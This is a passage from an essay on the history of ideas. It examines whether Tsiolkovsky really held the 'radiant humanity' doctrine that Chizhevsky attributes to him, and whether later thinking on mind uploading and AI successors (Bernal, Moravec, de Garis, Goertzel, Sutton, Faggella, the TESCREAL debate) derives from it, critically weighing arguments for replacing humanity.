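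The expansion of the universe is a further difficulty. It stretches light and drains its energy, while a proton at rest keeps its mass, so humanity would be giving up a durable store of energy for one that fades. The oldest light in the universe was at about 3,000 degrees above absolute zero when it set out and has since cooled to less than three. In a 2003 survey of the cosmic philosophy, Kaziutinsky points out that Tsiolkovsky rejected the theory of the expanding universe, so he would not have expected this problem.

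Expansion also makes the return to matter unlikely. Two photons can produce an electron and its antiparticle only if their combined energy is high enough, and light that has spread out and cooled has too little. A one-way change from matter to light is therefore the more plausible half of the theory, but anyone who accepts it has to explain how the new suns and planets could form.

### Did Tsiolkovsky say it?

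The best evidence that he did is the note Chizhevsky says he made at home. Apart from Tsiolkovsky's name and the length in years, it consists of a few phrases: the theory of cosmic eras, stages, the entropy of the atom, and radiant humanity. About thirty years later, Chizhevsky turned this into many pages of dialogue. Nobody remembers a conversation word for word for that long, so most of the wording must be his, even if the conversation took place as he says.

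Parts of the conversation sound as if they were written in the early 1960s. Tsiolkovsky predicts that the space age will begin in a few decades, and Chizhevsky was writing shortly after the first satellites and cosmonauts. The speaker also refers to the molecular structure of germ cells and says that entropy does not exist for open systems. Both topics attracted much more attention in the 1950s than in 1932. These details suggest that Chizhevsky updated what he remembered, but they don't prove it, because Tsiolkovsky really was hopeful about spaceflight and some biologists were already discussing hereditary molecules in 1932.

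A bigger problem is that the conversation fits poorly with what Tsiolkovsky wrote at the time. In the conversation, he says he no longer believes that ether fills space. Yet in *Citizens of the Universe*, a typescript dated 2 August 1933 that he corrected himself, he suggests that all matter may consist of ether particles. He describes a ladder of existence that rises from ether through hydrogen and the 92 known elements to plants, animals, humans and "higher creatures". He says ether particles last for decillions of years and then either break up into something simpler or join something more complex. He does not mention a change into radiation, although a list of the forms that matter can take would have been a natural place for it. The contradiction over ether is not complete, since he could have believed in ether particles without thinking that they filled space. But if he had just given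 up the ether, he would hardly have used it as his name for the basic spirit of the universe.

He was also an unlikely person to build a theory on Einstein's work. Salakhutdinov (2000), a hostile critic, quotes the manuscript of Tsiolkovsky's autobiography in *Блеск и нищета К. Э. Циолковского* ("The Splendour and Misery of K. E. Tsiolkovsky"). In the manuscript, Tsiolkovsky lists the heresies that had kept scientists from accepting him, including his denial of Einstein and his refutation of the second law of thermodynamics (the law that disorder in a closed system does not decrease). Yet in the conversation he relies on Einstein's formula and expects humanity to put the second law into effect inside the atom. He could have accepted the formula while rejecting the rest of relativity, but his use of the second law is harder to reconcile with his claim to have refuted it.

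At the end of the story, Chizhevsky has Tsiolkovsky predict a mind that knows everything, but Tsiolkovsky wrote elsewhere, in a passage that Kaziutinsky quotes, that complete knowledge of the cosmos "does not exist and never will". Kaziutinsky thinks that Tsiolkovsky's philosophy is full of contradictions, so one more would not prove much. But Kaziutinsky names infinity as one of the few principles that Tsiolkovsky never contradicted, and a universe that finally stops developing would contradict it.

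The conversation also leaves out the atom-spirit, to which death brings happiness in the booklets. Here death only breaks the body down into chemical elements, and "eternal bliss" is an old symbol for humanity's future. Tsiolkovsky calls the circulation of matter from a grave into a flower true but primitive, though he had based the hope he offered readers on that circulation since 1914.

Chizhevsky noticed the conflict. He writes that Tsiolkovsky had suddenly spoken of the end of matter, against everything he had said before, and that this was "either wrong or horrible". This counts in favour of Chizhevsky's account, because a friend who wanted to protect Tsiolkovsky's Soviet reputation had little reason to invent something so awkward, and Chizhevsky takes trouble to assure readers that the idea was still materialist, since radiation is a form of matter. On the other hand, *Pravda* had denounced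 Chizhevsky, while by the 1960s Tsiolkovsky was a national hero, so it would have been safer for Chizhevsky to attribute an idea of his own to Tsiolkovsky. He even has Tsiolkovsky say that they agree about the evolution of matter and differ only over how long it will take.

Tsiolkovsky's reported secrecy makes the account harder to check. In it, he tells Chizhevsky that the time has not come to publish these thoughts and that he does not even write them down. This would explain why no manuscript contains them, but the secrecy would be out of character. He had paid to print his reports of unknown intelligent forces, and he wrote down a lot of philosophy that he never published.

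Hagemeister suggests the idea may come from theosophy and the older Gnostic myth behind it, in which the bright part of the soul escapes the dark body and rises to a realm of light. This doesn't help decide whether the idea was Tsiolkovsky's or Chizhevsky's, since both lived in Kaluga and Siddiqi describes Chizhevsky as influenced by occult writings.

Scholars have generally repeated Chizhevsky's account without testing it. Hagemeister presents the change into radiation as Tsiolkovsky's doctrine, with Chizhevsky as his only source. He also cites the 1911 passage from the rocket treatise, but that passage doesn't mention radiation, and the endless progress it describes is the opposite of a final state without desire. Zvonova reviews a large literature on Chizhevsky's science, poetry and philosophy but lists no study of how reliable his recollections are.

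Siddiqi's summary could lead readers to credit the idea to *Monism of the Universe*. He writes that Tsiolkovsky expected humanity to evolve into immortal "energy or radiation", and in the next sentence he refers to *Monism* for the scientific basis. But he uses the booklet as a source for monism and panpsychism, and he quotes nothing from it about radiation. Kaziutinsky's survey covers Tsiolkovsky's metaphysics, ethics and plans for society but doesn't mention radiant humanity.

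Other lines from the conversation are also now mistaken for Tsiolkovsky's own writing. The famous remark that rockets are "only a way" of reaching space appears in the conversation, so it may come from Chizhevsky too. The website that hosts the English translation, the Radiant Humanity Project, lists Tsiolkovsky as the author.

The two men probably did talk about matter turning into radiation, since Chizhevsky was so uneasy about what he reported. Tsiolkovsky is much less likely to have set out the whole scheme of eras and cycles in the form Chizhevsky gave it, so "radiant humanity" should be credited to both men. Chizhevsky's papers, which are in the Archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, may contain better evidence. If the note is among them and really dates from 1932, the phrase is at least that old. The Academy put Tsiolkovsky's own archive online in 2008, so anyone who reads Russian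 can search it for a passage about people becoming light.

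## Did later ideas of uploaded minds and AI successors come from Tsiolkovsky?

There is little evidence that later ideas of uploaded minds and AI successors came from Tsiolkovsky. Most of the later writers with similar ideas do not mention him when presenting them, and the one who most clearly claims him as a predecessor took his summary of Tsiolkovsky from Wikipedia. Chizhevsky's account of radiant humanity was not published until 1977, which rules out some links.

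### Bernal's people of light

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the British physicist and Marxist J. D. Bernal (1929) pictured distant descendants of humans as clouds of atoms in space that communicate by radiation and may finally turn into light. He could not tell whether this would be an end or a beginning. The book came out three years before the date Chizhevsky gave for his conversation with Tsiolkovsky, so Bernal cannot have taken the idea from that conversation. Chizhevsky could have borrowed from Bernal, but there is no sign that he knew the book.

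Bernal reached this ending through surgery. In *The Flesh*, his chapter on the human body, people spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, which they use for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons then move the brain into a short cylinder, where machines supply it with blood and its nerves connect to artificial eyes and limbs. Later the brains connect to one another, by wire or radio, and form a compound mind. When an old brain in the group dies, a new one replaces it, and the others keep nearly all of the dead brain's memories. Synthetic parts gradually replace the living cells. Bernal called the result virtually a new species and gave the scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

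In some details Bernal came even closer to Tsiolkovsky's published work. He proposed space colonies in hollow globes ten miles across, each with a transparent shell. In one version, a network of vessels beneath the shell would carry a chlorophyll-like fluid that used sunlight to turn carbon dioxide back into food. Tsiolkovsky gave nearly the same equipment to a single living creature in *The Animal of Space*, also published in 1929. Both men compared the change from human to successor to the metamorphosis of an insect.

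Tsiolkovsky and Bernal very probably had not read each other before writing their own accounts. Tsiolkovsky's booklet was a small Russian edition printed in Kaluga, and Bernal discusses rockets at some length without naming him. They probably started from the same problem, how to live in a sealed space on sunlight, and knew the same biology. So even a detailed resemblance between two accounts of a posthuman future is weak evidence that one author borrowed from the other.

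Tsiolkovsky's whole system also promises happiness, while Bernal expected people of the future to discover that happiness "is not an end of life". Bernal thought the essential quality of life was daring, including the willingness to risk destroying oneself.

Bernal's influence is easier to document. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the book in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), and science fiction writers used its ideas for decades, some without knowing where they came from. An English-speaking futurist of the 1980s could have picked up all of these ideas from novels, with no Russian source.

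### Moravec's transplanted minds

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the best-known early cases for mind uploading in *Mind Children* (1988). Uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer by copying the organisation of the brain. Hagemeister cites the book in a footnote about radiant humanity as an example of such ideas "resurfacing". He offers no evidence that Moravec had read Tsiolkovsky, and similar ideas can arise independently.

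Moravec describes a different route to the idea. *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from the book, starts with Darwinian evolution, then compares the retina with computer vision programs to estimate that a computer would need to carry out ten trillion instructions a second to do a brain's work. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec 1986) credits one gentle method of transfer to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. Neither article mentions Tsiolkovsky.

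Moravec suggests that an uploaded mind could travel between planets as a laser message, which sounds like radiant humanity. But the beam only carries a recording, and the mind does not think again until a computer at the other end runs it. His proposal therefore avoids the problem that light in empty space cannot compute.

### Who calls themselves a cosmist?

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who worked on artificial brains, gave the name "Cosmists" to people who want to build "artilects", machines far more intelligent than humans. He was using the word by August 1997, when *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised his views for a mailing list. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis derives the word from "Cosmos" and doesn't mention Tsiolkovsky, although the name suggests a link with Russia. He calls the people who oppose the machines "Terrans", from the Latin for Earth, and predicts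 that a war between the two camps will kill billions.

De Garis's Cosmists would see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he calls himself both a Cosmist and a Terran, but writes that the loss of the human species would matter less to him than the artilects never being born. He concedes that this "sounds monstrous", but argues that one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings. *The Artilect War* estimates that an asteroid-sized artilect could process information faster than a brain by the same factor (10⁵² bits a second against 10¹⁶). He seems to have turned a ratio of speeds into a ratio of moral worth. Yet the same paper points out that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's speed and were nowhere near intelligent by human standards, so speed doesn't guarantee intelligence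 and can hardly measure worth.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), names Tsiolkovsky in *What Is Cosmism?*, part of an online draft of his manifesto. Goertzel calls him the most famous Russian cosmist and lists "radiant mankind" among his ideas, but he takes this summary from Wikipedia and says he is largely ignoring earlier uses of the word "cosmism". In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) says he chose the name "for lack of a better one". He traces the book's basic theme to science fiction and to reading about the Buddha between the ages of six and nine. He shares Tsiolkovsky's panpsychism, but supports it with a line from the American philosopher Charles Peirce.

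Goertzel does have one early Russian source, the mystic P. D. Ouspensky, whom he read two or three years after the books on Buddhism. Hagemeister lists Ouspensky with Blavatsky among the occult writers who liked the word "cosmic". If Hagemeister is right that Tsiolkovsky drew on theosophy, Tsiolkovsky and Goertzel may resemble each other partly because both read occult literature.

Later admirers gave the new cosmism an older origin. The back-cover text that Bookshare reproduces credits Tsiolkovsky and others with introducing the term "around 1900", some seventy years before its first known appearance in print. In *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism*, Giulio Prisco (2015) starts with the Russians and calls Goertzel's manifesto the movement's Bible. But he singles out Fedorov, and hopes to be photographed with him one day. Prisco also wrote most of the ten "cosmist convictions" that Goertzel printed.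 One is a promise to resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future", which is much closer to Fedorov's common task than to anything in Tsiolkovsky.

The timing also suggests that people traced these ideas to Russian cosmism only later. According to e-flux's *No Man's Space*, Russian cosmism remained a niche subject until the end of the 2000s, when transhumanists and other technology enthusiasts became more interested in it. By then Moravec's book was twenty years old, and de Garis had been talking about Cosmists for more than ten years.

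The Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011, after that interest had begun. He planned a robot body controlled by a person's brain by 2020, a robot body containing a transplanted human brain by 2025, an artificial brain carrying someone's personality by 2035, and a hologram-like body by 2045. Nobody has yet transplanted a human brain into a robot. The hologram looks like a step towards radiant humanity, but Itskov wanted it to preserve an individual person, whereas radiant humanity eventually has no separate individuals. Itskov named no philosophical source in the four steps, so the case that Tsiolkovsky influenced him rests on the hologram and on both men being Russian.

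### The C in TESCREAL

Cosmism has since become part of a political argument about AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres hold seven movements responsible for the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, two of its offshoots (extropianism and singularitarianism), cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means an online community concerned with clear thinking and the dangers of AI. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, money and a vision of utopia, and that they inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics.

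Gebru and Torres are referring to Goertzel's cosmism. His work on AGI gives them a good reason to include him, but it doesn't show that Tsiolkovsky influenced AI research. The charge of eugenics fits Tsiolkovsky better than Goertzel, since Tsiolkovsky wanted to stop people he ranked as imperfect from having children. But the eugenic ancestry they trace is mainly British and American.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already objected to the acronym in 2023, when Torres was using it in articles. They compared the argument to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignores the left-wing tradition of futurism, which includes Bernal. In 2024 the writer Ozy Brennan objected that the label lumps together people who disagree about much. Gebru and Torres can reply that people who disagree may still fund and employ one another, which fairly defends their claim about who is behind the race for AGI.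 The reply is less useful for the history of ideas, because belonging to the same social circle does not show where somebody got a belief.

### Should AI succeed humanity?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward), argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humanity. He said that nobody can decide humanity's course because nobody governs it as a whole. He expected researchers to eventually work out how intelligence works and to continue past the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

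This argument is weaker than it looks. Researchers have mostly kept to bans on human cloning so far, although no world government enforces them. Intelligence is also only loosely linked to power, since a country's rulers are usually not its most intelligent people. Even if succession were inevitable, it could still be a disaster. Sutton makes a separate case for welcoming succession. He sees designed minds as the next stage in the history of the universe after stars, planets and life, and thinks people could be proud of them as their offspring.

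Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer it to humanity as the ruler of the future. It would have to be conscious and keep creating new powers and new kinds of value. He does not assume that whatever replaces humans will be good, and he favours international governance of AI partly because a race between companies or countries could produce something that meets neither condition. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so the first condition is hard to check.

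Torres opposes both men's hopes and calls the wish for such a replacement "pro-extinctionism". Torres says "human extinction" can mean either the end of our species or its end without successors. People who promise to prevent extinction sometimes mean only that there will be successors, and their plans may still leave no humans alive. This is a strong point because it holds even if the machines turn out to be conscious and happy.

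None of the three builds on Tsiolkovsky in these arguments. Sutton's sequence from stars to designed minds sounds a little like the cosmic eras, but the resemblance is unsurprising after Bernal.

### What would be left of Ivanov?

We can compare these futures by asking what would happen in each to Ivanov, a person from Tsiolkovsky's own writing. Tsiolkovsky imagined an exact duplicate of Ivanov to argue that feeling belongs to matter.

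Moravec considers the same case and reaches the opposite conclusion. He distinguishes "body identity", the view that a person is the stuff of the body, from "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the body, and he defends the second. In his view, the person survives if the process continues in other material, and the rest is "mere jelly". By this classification, Tsiolkovsky believed in a form of body identity in which the body is a single atom.

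| | What survives of Ivanov | Who consents | What is supposed to make up for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused atoms (Tsiolkovsky) | Particles that passed through his brain, without his memories or character | Nobody, since it happens to everyone who dies | The atoms' future lives will nearly all be happy |
| Uploading (Moravec) | His memories, character and way of thinking | Ivanov, if he chooses the operation | Nothing essential has been lost |
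| An AI that inherits only values | Nothing of his own, though the AI may share some of his values | Its builders | The AI's greater abilities or better experiences |

Uploading preserves the most of Ivanov, at least at first. In Moravec's version, he stays awake while a robot surgeon simulates his brain one thin layer at a time. He holds a button that lets him try each simulation before the surgeon removes the tissue. If he notices no difference, the surgeon continues until the skull is empty and the old body dies. The test would show that the simulation sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, but not that it feels anything, because Ivanov would say that all was well as long as those signals arrived. The essay *Pattern Identity* also makes the more basic objection that a theory of what a person is gives no evidence that anyone could carry out the transfer.

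Copies make the difficulty worse. Moravec argues that if a machine makes two Ivanovs and someone kills one at once, the person lives on in the other, but if both live separately for a year, the killing is murder. Suppose a scan leaves the original Ivanov unharmed. On Moravec's view, killing him in the first few seconds would be only a small loss. If Ivanov objected, Moravec would call his fear left over from a time when everyone had only one copy. But this explains where the fear came from without showing that it is mistaken, and Ivanov can still refuse to die even if he agreed to be copied.

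Moravec does not expect uploaded people to stay separate for long, either. They would trade memories and skills until each remembered mostly other people's experiences and the idea of "you" became fuzzy. By Moravec's own standard, Ivanov would then be gone, since hardly any of his pattern would be left in one place. Ivanov might have agreed to every exchange without agreeing to the result. Moravec would also merge the minds of dolphins, elephants and whales into the same civilisation, but he does not discuss how they could consent.

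Consent is hardest to find for AI successors. De Garis's Terrans object that Cosmists who build artilects risk everyone's life as well as their own. When he asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger, they usually split about evenly. Even a clear majority could not consent on behalf of those who voted no. *What Is Cosmism?* takes a gentler view, in which uploading is voluntary and some people remain human. That would depend on the new minds continuing to leave those people alone.

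The three futures also differ in who receives the compensation. Tsiolkovsky promised it to Ivanov himself, so he had to argue that the happy atom would still be Ivanov. That argument is the weakest part of his system. Moravec has to argue that the copy is Ivanov. Someone who welcomes an AI that inherits only values does not have to argue that it is Ivanov, but must explain why its good life justifies his loss. The usual answer is Sutton's comparison with children. Parents do accept that their children will outlive them and live differently, but the parents would have died anyway, and their children do not normally need them to disappear.
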